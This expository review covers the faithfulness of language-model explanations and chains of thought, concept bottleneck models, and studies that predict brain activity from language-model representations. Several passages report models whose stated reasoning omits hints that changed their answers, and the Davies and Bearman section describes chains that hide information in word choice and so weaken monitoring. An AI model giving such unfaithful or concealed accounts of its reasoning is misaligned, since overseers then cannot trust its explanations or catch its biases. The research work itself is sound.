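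In a hint experiment, the researcher knows one cause of the answer before reading the explanation, because adding the hint changed the answer. If the explanation then mentions only chemistry, it has left out something that mattered. (A few answers may switch to the hinted option by chance, and in those cases there is nothing to disclose.)

A plausible explanation offers no such comparison. Whether it counts as evidence depends on how much more often faithful explanations are plausible than unfaithful ones:

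$$\frac{P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{plausible})}{P(\text{unfaithful} \mid \text{plausible})} = \frac{P(\text{plausible} \mid \text{faithful})}{P(\text{plausible} \mid \text{unfaithful})} \times \frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})}$$

Language models write convincingly about most subjects. If 90 percent of both faithful and unfaithful explanations sound right, the fact that one sounds right does not change the odds that it is faithful. But if 80 percent of unfaithful explanations omit a decisive hint and only 10 percent of faithful ones do, an omission multiplies the odds that the explanation is unfaithful by eight.

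Zaman and Srivastava (2025) in effect dispute the 10 percent in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that any short text must leave out much of what a network computes, so a chain that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They tested three small models from 2024 and 2025, and the usual test labelled at least 80 percent of the models' chains unfaithful. When they replaced those chains with an ellipsis, the answer often changed, in up to 60 percent of cases for one model and hint, so the text had contributed to the answer. They also found that chains could transmit part of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint.

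They then generated many chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ would mention the hint. If $c$ of $n$ chains mention it, the estimate is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at $k = 16$, which Zaman and Srivastava consider a sign of incompleteness. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and more samples hardly helped with two less conversational hints. The 0.9 is also less reassuring than it looks, because a user normally reads one chain, and if each chain had just a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would still give $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$.

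Their distinction is still useful. When a chain omits a hint, the rest of it may still be true and may still have contributed to the answer. But a reader who relied on the chain would have missed a cause, which is the failure that matters to someone checking whether a model is biased. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes one way this can happen. The hint may act as a slight bias that accumulates over many sentences, none of which mentions it.

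### Predicting a model from its explanation

Hints test only causes that a researcher has planted. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Other models then predict its answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

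$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent. Scores ranged from 11 to 37 percent across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of cases. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

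Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

An explanation with a good score is informative about a model's behaviour but may still be unfaithful to how the model works. The two review models, Model A and Model B, give identical ratings, so "Good service adds a star" predicts the ratings of both, but it describes how only Model A produces them.

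Other recent results depend on the measure. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own prediction would change. The success rate rose 12 points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues found a clear benefit of size in one family of open models but none among commercial models, and Young found almost no relation between size and disclosure. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) edited the scenarios behind decisions by four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models' stated reasons left out some factors that changed the decision and stressed others that had little influence.

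Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each needing its own test. The model may justify an answer it has already settled on, which researchers can expose with hints. It may need the extra computation that writing the chain provides, even though the words don't reflect that computation, which researchers can test by altering the chain. Or it may hide information in its choice of words, in which case paraphrasing the chain should lower performance. They found that no leading developer reports a full set of such tests. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, indicates that its chains are less faithful in some scenarios than those of an earlier model.

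### Models that must use named concepts

Another approach is to build the explanation into the model. Koh and colleagues did this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One network, $h$, predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and a second, $g$, predicts the answer from those concepts alone:

$$\hat{c} = h(x), \qquad \hat{y} = g(\hat{c})$$

A restaurant model of this kind would first score food, service and noise, then compute the star rating from those scores. If it misjudges the service, a person can correct that score and get a new rating. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues for this design on the grounds that the concepts should explain the prediction well, because all the information behind it has to pass through them.

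The objection is that a concept score can carry information about things other than that concept. Suppose the star rating is $1 + 4p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the food is good. The model gives $p = 1.0$ to reviews that praise the food, but $p = 0.6$ if they also complain about the price. Both scores count as "good food", so the concept predictions are perfectly accurate. But the ratings are 5 and 3.4 stars because of price, which is not on the list of concepts.

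Training both networks together can encourage this, because it rewards $h$ for encoding useful information about the answer in the concept scores. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) compares this with training them separately, where $g$ learns from the true concept values and receives the predicted probabilities only when the model is in use. Separate training removes the incentive, but a probability can still happen to reflect something other than its concept.

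Many newer designs give each concept a whole vector instead of one number, which leaves much more room for other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) objects that the model has to be able to predict the concept from its vector, but nothing prevents the vector from containing other information as well. Here too, a model may not use the extra information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested several designs on artificial images of robots after leaving one relevant concept, the shape of the feet, off the list of concepts. One design, CEM, encoded the foot shape anyway but made little use of it.

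*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) proposes testing for hidden routes by intervention. If a model bypasses its concepts, correcting or corrupting them should change its answers less. A small change therefore suggests a bypass, but a large one doesn't prove that the scores contain only the information their names describe. In the restaurant example, changing $p$ from 1.0 to 0 cuts the rating from 5 stars to 1, even though $p$ still carries information about price.

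## Predicting brain activity from language model representations

Neuroscientists give a person and a language model the same text, then test how well the model's activations predict the person's brain activity. Some do this to learn how the brain processes language, and others to learn what the activations contain.

### What the recordings measure

Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, used two methods of recording brain activity, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and magnetoencephalography (MEG). fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and can locate activity to within 2 or 3 millimetres, but the blood responds slowly, peaking about six seconds after the stimulus. MEG measures the magnetic field outside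 the skull up to 1,000 times a second, but can locate the source only to within several centimetres.

Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes that surgeons place directly on the cortex. According to *Linguistics and human brain*, it gives high resolution in time and space. Because it requires surgery, the participants are usually a few patients who need the electrodes for medical reasons, and the electrodes cover only part of the brain.

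### Building an encoding model

An encoding model is a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from features of the stimulus. In Toneva and Wehbe's fMRI data, eight people read a chapter of a Harry Potter book one word at a time, at half a second per word. The scanner took an image every two seconds, so four words appeared during each image. The procedure for one layer of BERT was as follows:

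1. Run BERT on the chapter and record the layer's activation for each word.
2. Average the activations of the words that appeared during each image.
3. To allow for the slow blood response, join the averages from the four preceding images into one long vector, $z_t$.
4. For each voxel, fit a ridge regression from $z_t$ to the signal on three quarters of the data.
5. Predict the signal for the remaining quarter, and repeat until every quarter has served as the test.

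For a voxel with signal $y_t$ at image $t$, the regression finds the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_t (y_t - w \cdot z_t)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A layer of this version of BERT represents each word with 768 numbers, so each voxel needs its own 4 × 768 = 3,072 weights, and each reader had at least 25,000 voxels. But 45 minutes of reading gives only about 1,350 images. Without the penalty, the regression could fit the training images perfectly and still predict new ones badly.

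MEG has no such lag. Toneva and Wehbe divided the half-second after each word into 20 steps and scored the predictions separately for each sensor and step.

The usual score is the correlation between predicted and recorded signals on held-out data. Toneva and Wehbe instead tested whether the predictions could identify which of two 40-second stretches of text the person had been reading.

### The noise ceiling

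Even a perfect model could not predict a recording exactly, because part of the signal has nothing to do with the text. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, therefore divide the correlation by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation that any predictor could reach:

$$\text{brain score} = \frac{r}{c}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation on held-out data and $c$ is the ceiling, which they estimate from how reliable the recordings are. Suppose a voxel's response to the text has a variance of 1 and independent noise adds a variance of 9. A model that predicted the response exactly would have a correlation of $\sqrt{1/(1+9)} \approx 0.32$ with the recording. If a real model reaches 0.24, its brain score is 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.75.

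The ceilings of the three datasets in the study were 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20. Dividing by ceilings this low has a large effect, so a correlation of 0.16 becomes a score of 50 percent on the first dataset and 94 percent on the second. An error in the ceiling also changes the score a lot. If the second ceiling were really 0.20, the score on that dataset would be 80 percent instead of 94.

On the first dataset, the predictions of a model with a brain score of 100 percent have a correlation of only about 0.32 with the recording, so they explain about a tenth of its variance. Because the score is a ratio of correlations and explained variance depends on the square of the correlation, a model that scores 50 percent explains about 25 percent of the variance that a perfect model could explain.

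### Encoding, decoding and similarity

Decoding does the opposite, predicting the stimulus from brain activity. For example, a decoder might predict whether someone is reading about a tool or an animal. Probes decode a language model's activations in the same way. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the idea to neuroscience studies from the 2000s. Shen and colleagues' Encoding Probe predicts activations from named features, so it is the counterpart of an encoding model.

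Representational similarity analysis compares a language model with the brain without predicting brain activity. The researcher measures how different the model's activations are for every pair of sentences, does the same for the brain responses, and correlates the two sets of differences. For example, three sentences might describe a sinking boat, a sinking ship and a bowl of soup. If the differences between the pairs (boat–ship, boat–soup, ship–soup) are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 in the model and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 in the brain, the correlation is 0.89.

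Representational similarity analysis compares how much pairs of sentences differ in the model with how much they differ in the brain, without fitting any weights. A regression can ignore most of an activation and use only the small part that helps, so a model can predict a voxel well even if it groups sentences quite differently from the brain. Schrimpf and colleagues report that their regression scores carried over to a measure based on pairwise differences.

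Neuroscientists have long known that a decoder can succeed for uninteresting reasons. Ivanova and colleagues describe the problem of "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from retinal activity, but that would not mean that the retina recognises objects. Pimentel and colleagues make the same point about language models when they argue that activations hold as much information as the text.

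As with probes, a common response is to allow only linear decoders. Ivanova and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation of what the next brain region or layer could extract, but not a safe one, because many computations within neurons are nonlinear, as are most of the steps between a language model's layers. They want researchers to choose the decoder to suit the question. An unrestricted decoder can show whether a concept can be predicted at all, as when diagnosing a disorder from brain scans. If the question is whether later stages could use the information, researchers have to justify the limits they place on the decoder.

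Encoding models are better than decoding models for comparing sets of features. Phonetic and syntactic features might be equally easy to decode from a brain region, but if the phonetic ones explain more of its activity, the region is closer to a phonetic processor. However, Shen and colleagues cautioned that the richer set of features has an advantage in this comparison. According to Ivanova and colleagues, a list of every letter in a sentence would almost certainly predict activity better than syntactic labels, without revealing much about the representation. Language models raise the same problem because a layer supplies hundreds or thousands of numbers per word, which carry information about spelling, grammar and topic. It's not very surprising if these numbers predict activity better than a short list of linguistic labels does.

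### What encoding and decoding show about causes

*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) works out which causal conclusions each type of model permits. Those conclusions also depend on whether the experimental condition comes before or after the brain activity.

In a stimulus-based experiment, researchers choose at random what to show a person and then record the person's brain activity. If a signal varies with the stimulus, the stimulus must have affected it, because neither the brain nor anything else could have influenced a random choice. In a response-based experiment, researchers record brain activity before the person acts, such as by moving a hand. The researchers cannot randomise the response, so a signal that varies with it may cause the response or share a cause with it.

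Decoders are harder to interpret. Suppose that the stimulus $S$ is +1 or −1, that $X_2$ is a background rhythm unrelated to it, and that another signal is

$$X_1 = S + X_2$$

The rhythm, $X_2$, carries no information about the stimulus, $S$, by itself. But $X_1 - X_2 = S$, so a good decoder uses both signals, and a researcher could wrongly conclude from this that the rhythm responds to the stimulus. A researcher could also wrongly conclude that a signal does not respond to the stimulus because the decoder doesn't need it. If the stimulus affects $X_1$, which in turn affects $X_2$, a decoder that already has $X_1$ gains nothing from $X_2$, even though $X_2$ does respond to the stimulus.

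Combining the two kinds of model allows further conclusions:

| Result for one brain signal | Stimulus-based experiment | Response-based experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Varies with the condition | Effect of the stimulus | Possible cause of the response |
| Does not vary with the condition | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Helps a decoder that has all the other signals | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
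| Does not help such a decoder | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Varies, but does not help the decoder | Indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| Does not vary, but helps the decoder | Context, like the rhythm above | Context |

Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to scalp recordings from 18 men who either rested or planned to reach for a target. Rhythms over the areas for movement, vision or both appeared to be direct effects of the instruction to plan. Rhythms in regions such as the anterior cingulate cortex appeared to respond only through other parts of the brain. "Direct" here means that no other signal in the analysis lies in between, though an unrecorded one always could. The rules also assume that researchers can detect every dependence between signals, which is difficult with limited data.

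Most studies of language models and the brain are stimulus-based, because people read or hear a text that someone else chose. An encoding model therefore predicts effect from cause, and its success can show that the text affected the voxel, which was hardly in doubt. Researchers want to know which property of the text had the effect, but this is hard to tell because grammar, topic and word length don't vary independently at random in a natural story. The language model is also not part of the causal chain from the page to the brain, so we can't use the rules to conclude that the brain computes what the model computes.

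### Layers and context

Toneva and Wehbe tested ELMo, BERT, Transformer-XL (a transformer designed for long texts) and the Universal Sentence Encoder, giving each different amounts of preceding text. In the three models with several layers, the middle layers predicted brain activity best once the context was longer than 15 words. Only Transformer-XL kept improving as the context grew.

They interpreted the predictions using earlier fMRI results, which showed that some language regions respond both to isolated words and to longer passages, while others respond only to passages. A model's vector for the latest word mainly predicted activity in the first group. Representations of the last ten words from ELMo, BERT and Transformer-XL predicted parts of both groups. This fits the idea that these representations combine the latest word with what came before.

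MEG data from three people who read the same chapter provided a check. ELMo's word vectors and the number of letters in a word predicted some of the same activity over the visual cortex, starting 100 milliseconds after the word appeared. This is where and when one would expect the brain to process a word's appearance.

Toneva and Wehbe also tried to use what they had learned to improve BERT. Replacing the learned attention in one of the early layers with equal weights improved the prediction of brain activity for contexts of up to 25 words. They then tested the altered models on 13 grammatical tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are", and report that these models significantly outperformed the original on eight.

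That count uses the best result from any altered version on each task. The version with an altered sixth layer was significantly better on four tasks, but on another its accuracy fell from 95 to 91 percent. The results suggest that learned attention in the early layers is sometimes unhelpful for grammar, but they do not show that any single change guided by brain data makes BERT better at grammar overall.

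The advantage of the middle layers has held up better. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino, 2026) cites several later studies that also found it, including *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022).

### Forty-three models

Toneva and Wehbe had warned against ranking different models by how well their layers predict the brain, because each model may organise its information differently. Schrimpf and colleagues argued that patterns across many models can reveal which properties make a model brain-like. They compared 43 models, from simple word vectors to the largest version of GPT-2. They used only voxels, electrodes and regions in the brain's language network, which they located by comparing responses to sentences with responses to strings of nonwords.

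The table gives the results for GPT2-xl, the largest version. The last column is the score multiplied by the ceiling, which shows roughly how well the predictions matched the recordings themselves.

| Dataset | Noise ceiling | Brain score (%) | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading short passages | 0.32 | Close to 100 | 0.32 |
| ECoG, reading sentences | 0.17 | Close to 100 | 0.17 |
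| fMRI, listening to stories | 0.20 | 32 | 0.06 |

Schrimpf and colleagues summarise their results by saying that the best models explain nearly all the explainable variance in brain responses to sentences, compared with at most 30 to 50 percent for earlier generations of models. This summary fits two of the datasets, but for continuous stories, which are closest to everyday listening, the best models explained less than half of the explainable variance.

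Transformers generally did better than recurrent networks and word vectors, and larger models did better than smaller ones. A model's score on the passages correlated with its scores on the other two datasets, at 0.50 for the sentences and 0.63 for the stories.

The result that attracted the most attention was that models that predicted the next word more accurately had higher brain scores, with an average correlation of 0.44. Next-word accuracy therefore accounted for roughly a fifth of the variance in brain scores (0.44² is about 0.19). No other language task in the study showed such a relation. Models with random weights also scored well above chance, and their scores correlated with those of the trained versions. Schrimpf and colleagues take this as evidence that a network's design contributes to its fit.

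### The case for shared prediction

Schrimpf and colleagues conclude that the language regions of the brain are "optimized for predictive processing", which helps people understand what they hear or read. On this view, people understand speech quickly because they constantly anticipate what comes next, and a network trained to predict words develops similar representations because its task is similar. They consider GPT-2 the most plausible model of the mind among transformers because it uses only the words so far, as a listener must, whereas BERT also uses later ones.

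Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, make the case in more detail. They recorded ECoG from nine people who listened to a 30-minute podcast. They argue that the brain and models of this kind share three principles:

- Both predict the next word before it arrives.
- Both compare the prediction with the actual word, which gives a measure of surprise.
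- Both represent a word in a way that depends on its context.

Researchers usually measure surprise as surprisal, which they calculate from the probability that a language model gives a word:

$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{preceding words})$$

After "She takes her coffee with cream and", a model might give "sugar" a probability of 0.5 and "socks" a probability of 0.001. The surprisal is then 1 bit for "sugar" and about 10 bits for "socks". *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400* reviews evidence that surprisal predicts the size of the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word. However, surprisal from recent models predicts too large a response in some cases and too small a one in others, such as some grammatical errors. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*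 notes that reading times also vary with predictability.

However, a brain response after a word is not decisive evidence that the listener predicted it, because a word that suits its context may simply be easier to process when it arrives. The argument therefore relies heavily on Goldstein and colleagues' claim about activity before the word.

The correlation with next-word accuracy may also have another explanation. To predict words well, a model has to learn a lot about grammar, meaning and the world, and any of this could improve its brain score whether or not the brain makes predictions. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* reports that the correlation does not hold when the same three datasets are analysed differently, and *Stimulus dependencies* argues that the activity before a word could occur even if the brain does not predict the word.

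### Grammar and the left hemisphere

Damage to the left side of the brain is much more likely to impair language than damage to the right, but early encoding models predicted both sides about equally well. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier later found that larger and better models predict the left side more accurately than the right. In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), they investigate which ability the models acquire when this difference appears.

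They used brain recordings of people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in a scanner for over an hour and a half, and averaged the signals of all 49 English speakers to reduce noise. Their main model was OLMo-2 7B, from 2024, and they compared ten of its checkpoints, from 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens of training text. At each checkpoint, they tested the model's abilities and measured how much better it predicted activity in the left hemisphere than in the right. One grammar test contains 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?", and the model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

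The left-right difference rose abruptly at around 10 billion tokens. Scores on the grammar tests and the quality of the grammar in text the model wrote rose over the same stretch of training. The model learned to recognise correctly nested brackets much earlier, and its scores on school mathematics, science questions and common-sense reasoning rose later. Two Pythia models showed the same pattern. OLMo-2's grammar developed later in French and Chinese than in English, as one would expect from a model trained mostly on English, and so did the left-right difference in recordings from 28 French and 35 Chinese speakers.

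The agreement across languages is the strongest part of this evidence, because the brain measure shifted along with the model's grammar. But the study compares when two changes happened, so any other ability that appeared at the same stage would fit the result equally well. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier warn against concluding that grammar alone drives the fit to the brain, citing Kauf and colleagues' 2024 finding that changing the meaning of sentences affected brain scores more than changing their word order. A model's overall brain score also begins to rise before its grammar improves, so the result concerns only the difference between the hemispheres.

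### Models specialised for one kind of thinking

Most studies use one model for the whole brain and average its scores, although different regions do different work. In *Cognitive expert language models better align with the corresponding brain systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made six specialised versions each of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Phi-4 14B: one each for sensory, spatial, numerical, social and abstract content, and one for reasoning. They made one set of versions with instructions in the prompt and another by further training, then tested both sets on three fMRI datasets with 62 participants.

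For most of the data, they took the brain regions from Neurosynth, a database of locations reported in published fMRI studies. For each region, they ranked the six versions by how much better they predicted activity inside the region than outside it. If specialisation made no difference, the matching version would have an average rank of 3.5. With prompted Llama on recordings of three people listening to stories, the average rank was 1.94. The matching versions ranked better than chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and the difference was significant in 12.

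Sourati and colleagues also made versions with irrelevant specialities, such as zebra stripes and vintage typewriters, and versions trained on altered writing styles, such as pirate English. Training on the altered styles changed the models' representations nearly four times as much as training on the cognitive domains, but did not produce the same match to brain regions. So a large change to a model is not enough to produce that match. A stricter control gave the model words from a domain without telling it to specialise in that domain. The specialised versions did better than this control in seven of nine comparisons, but for Qwen on the two story datasets, the words alone worked as well or better.

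The effects are tiny. Pooled over all participants, the matching version's correlation with activity in its region was about 0.001 higher than that of the others. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a whole-brain average would miss the effect. Sourati and colleagues suggest that specialisation brings out structure that was already present in a model trained only on text. Better prediction of a "social" region does not establish that the model represents social thinking, because, as Toneva and Wehbe had cautioned, a region active in one task may take part in many others.

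### Speaking as well as listening

Nakagi and colleagues studied conversation instead of stories. Seven Japanese speakers each lay in a scanner and chatted about everyday topics with someone outside. The researchers used three language models adapted to Japanese, with 8 to 21 billion parameters, and fitted separate encoding models for what the participants said and what they heard.

In both cases the middle layers predicted activity best, and accuracy improved as the model received more of the conversation, up to 32 seconds, the longest context tested. For speaking, accuracy was high across layers in areas that control movement and sensation, while for listening it was high in areas that process sound.

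To find out which information mattered, they removed features from the activations with LEACE and fitted the encoding models again. At a middle layer of the Llama model, removing information about which words occurred lowered accuracy by 42 percent for speaking and 34 percent for listening. Removing information about the number of phrases lowered it by about 8 percent for both. The features overlap, and LEACE can remove more of the activation when the labels are more detailed, so these figures don't reliably rank the features by importance.

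When Nakagi and colleagues separated the features' contributions, the number of phrases mattered most around the movement areas during speaking and the auditory areas during listening. They suggest that this number reflects how long someone spoke. So in those areas, a model's activations can predict brain activity partly because they carry information about the amount of speech, regardless of what the words mean.

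## What a high brain score supports

Many researchers treat a high brain score as evidence about how the brain processes language. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. A language model's activations predict brain activity for text outside the training data.
2. The activity they predict reflects language processing.
3. No simpler feature of the text predicts it as well.
4. Therefore, the model and the brain process language in similar ways.

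*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, published in *Nature Communications* in April 2026, tests this argument on the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues used to compare 43 models. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran 36 of those models again and added eight newer ones from the Llama 3.2 and RWKV-4 families. They reached four conclusions:

- Researchers should not mix neighbouring recordings between training and test data, as Schrimpf and colleagues did.
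- Without this mixing, the main results about trained models do not hold.
- Position in the text and the number of words predict brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL on two of the datasets, and at least as well as an untrained GPT2-XL on all three.
- Simple features, including word vectors that ignore context, account for more than 80 percent of the variance that GPT2-XL explains.

The same group had made part of this case in a preprint, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024). They point out that the conclusion follows only if the second premise is true, and studies often assume that premise without testing it.

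### Neighbouring scans in training and test data

The first premise requires test data that are really new. In one of the three datasets, ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time, and each sentence gives one brain response per voxel. Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits, which assign sentences to the training or test data at random. The regression may then be trained on the responses to the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage and tested on the response to the third. A contiguous split instead holds out whole passages for testing.

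Shuffling is a problem because brain responses recorded close together resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. Suppose that a tenth of the variance in a voxel's response is common to all four sentences of a passage and the rest is independent. Someone who knows only which passage a sentence comes from can predict its response by averaging the responses to the other three. If the total variance is 1, the correlation between prediction and response is

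$$r = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.1 + 0.9/3}} \approx 0.16$$

The noise ceiling for this dataset was 0.32, so the method would get a brain score of about 50 percent without using any of the text. With a contiguous split, it would score zero because it would have no other responses from the passage to average.

The Los Angeles group built a predictor on this principle. It gives neighbouring sentences in a passage similar numbers and different passages unrelated ones. On shuffled splits, GPT2-XL did not predict significantly better than this autocorrelation model on any of the three datasets. The autocorrelation model accounted for more than 80 percent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the passage data, more than 50 percent in the ECoG recordings of people reading sentences, and nearly all of it in the fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. In Feghhi and colleagues' earlier analysis,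 the autocorrelation model scored higher than GPT2-XL in both experiments that make up the passage data.

GPT2-XL's score may not have come entirely from timing. Sentences in the same passage also share a topic, so some of what the autocorrelation model predicts may be a response to language. With shuffled splits, we can't separate that response from the effect of timing.

Kauf and colleagues have pointed out that shuffling may have an advantage, because the training data then cover more topics. But the passage dataset has three or four passages on every topic, so researchers can hold out whole passages and still train on every topic. The Los Angeles group found eight studies that used shuffled splits, only one of which clearly reported this. Of 28 studies that used other datasets, only one shuffled, so the problem mostly concerns work on these three datasets.

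### Results with whole passages held out

With contiguous splits, GPT2-XL's scores fell but stayed significantly above those of the autocorrelation model, which dropped to zero. So the first premise survives in a weaker form, since GPT2-XL does predict responses to new passages. Most of the comparisons between models did not survive:

| Finding of Schrimpf and colleagues | Result with contiguous splits |
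|---|---|
| Models that predict the next word better have higher brain scores | No significant correlation among models that use context |
| Transformers that read from left to right, such as GPT-2, score highest | No consistent advantage over bidirectional transformers or recurrent networks |
| Models that score well on one dataset score well on the others | Significant in one of nine comparisons among models that use context |
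| Models that use context score higher than static word vectors | Confirmed on all three datasets |

The correlation with next-word accuracy returned when the researchers included the two sets of static word vectors, which are bad at predicting words and have low brain scores. Two such points can produce a correlation even if there is none among the other models.

A real correlation can fail to reach significance in a sample of 34 models. If the models were independent, a true correlation of 0.44, the average that Schrimpf and colleagues reported, would reach significance in one dataset about 84 percent of the time, and a true correlation of 0.3 only about half the time.

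How researchers summarise a model's activations for a sentence also affects the ranking. Schrimpf and colleagues used the activation of the last token. With this method, left-to-right transformers scored significantly higher than bidirectional ones in 51 percent of the comparisons on the passage data, even with contiguous splits. Averaging or summing the activations over the whole sentence reduced the share to below 10 percent.

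The choice of split also largely reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. On the passages, the early and late layers scored highest with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. The correlation between the two sets of layer scores was between −0.60 and −0.86. The contiguous result agrees with Toneva and Wehbe's earlier finding, in other recordings, that the middle layers do better.

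### Position, number of words and word vectors

To test the third premise, the Los Angeles group asked how much of GPT2-XL's success simpler features could account for. They fitted one regression with the simple features, one with GPT2-XL's activations and one with both, then calculated

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{GPT2-XL}}}$$

As an invented example, suppose the simple features explain 4.5 percent of the variance in a recording, GPT2-XL explains 5.0 percent, and both together explain 5.2 percent. GPT2-XL then adds 0.7 percentage points to what the simple features explain, so $\Omega = 1 - 0.7/5.0 = 86$ percent.

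For the passages, simple features (a sentence's position in the passage, its number of words and its static GloVe word vectors) accounted for more than 85 percent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. Word position alone accounted for more than 80 percent for the ECoG sentences, and position and number of words accounted for nearly all of it for the stories. Adding GPT2-XL to the simple features improved the prediction significantly in about 3.4 percent of the voxels and 4.7 percent of the electrodes, but in none of the regions in the story data. The results were similar for RoBERTa-Large, a Llama model and an RWKV model.

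Position and number of words accounted for more than 98 percent of the variance that an untrained GPT2-XL explained in each dataset. In the 2024 analysis, sentence length and position predicted the passage data better than any combination of features that included the untrained network. These findings weaken the case, based on untrained networks, that the transformer's design is itself brain-like.

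Feghhi and colleagues explain how a network with random weights can carry information about a sentence's length and position. One of GPT-2's operations turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, so every token's activation contains a small positive component. If that component is 0.1 per token, summing over a sentence gives 0.8 for 8 tokens and 1.6 for 16, and a linear regression can recover the length from the sum. GPT-2 also adds a fixed vector for each position in the text. Even if those vectors are random, sentences at the same place in a passage get similar activations.

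The third premise therefore fails for most of the variance that GPT2-XL explains in these datasets. But a simple feature can predict well because it is correlated with something interesting. In the ECoG data, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, which the original researchers interpreted as the construction of meaning. A word count would predict this rise. The Los Angeles group accepts that position may predict activity because it varies with linguistic content, because the brain represents position itself, or both.

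### Small datasets and evidence from larger ones

The main limitation of the reanalysis is its small datasets. They contain recordings from ten, five and five people, and the ECoG participants read only 52 sentences. With so little data, a regression on thousands of activation values can overfit even with a penalty on large weights, which puts large language models at a disadvantage against a few simple features. In the story data, GPT2-XL explained so little variance that $\Omega$, which divides by that variance, is unstable.

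The group also lists narrower limits. They analysed only the brain's language network, where position and number of words may predict unusually well, and they did not test how the preparation of the recordings affected the results. They used the test data to choose the best layer, as Schrimpf and colleagues did, and to choose the settings of their simple features. Using separate validation data for these choices gave nearly identical results.

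They also emphasise that their findings do not discredit the whole field. Studies with more participants, or with longer and more natural stories, often find that better next-word predictors have higher brain scores. However, one study found this relation within families of models but not between them, and Caucheteux and King found that brain scores can stop following next-word accuracy as training continues. So the original correlation may exist in larger datasets, but the three small ones are poor evidence for it.

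### What the predicted activity reflects

The second premise is hard to establish even with more data, because sound and meaning vary together in speech. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used the brain recordings of English, Chinese and French speakers listening to *The Little Prince*. They avoided the problem of shuffled scans by holding out a complete ten-minute run each time. Multilingual BERT's highest scores in English were in the primary auditory cortex, which processes sound, although BERT receives only text.

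Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, looked for the part of an activation that does the predicting. They forced the regression to pass through a small number of dimensions:

$$\hat{Y} = Z A C$$

where $Z$ contains the model's activations, $A$ reduces each activation to $k$ numbers, and $C$ predicts every voxel or electrode from those $k$ numbers. They then raised $k$ until the prediction stopped improving. Across two sets of recordings from electrodes inside the brain and one fMRI dataset, 1 to 3 percent of the original dimensions were enough to match the full score. For the podcast recordings, the average was 20 dimensions. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which activations vary most, usually needed hundreds.

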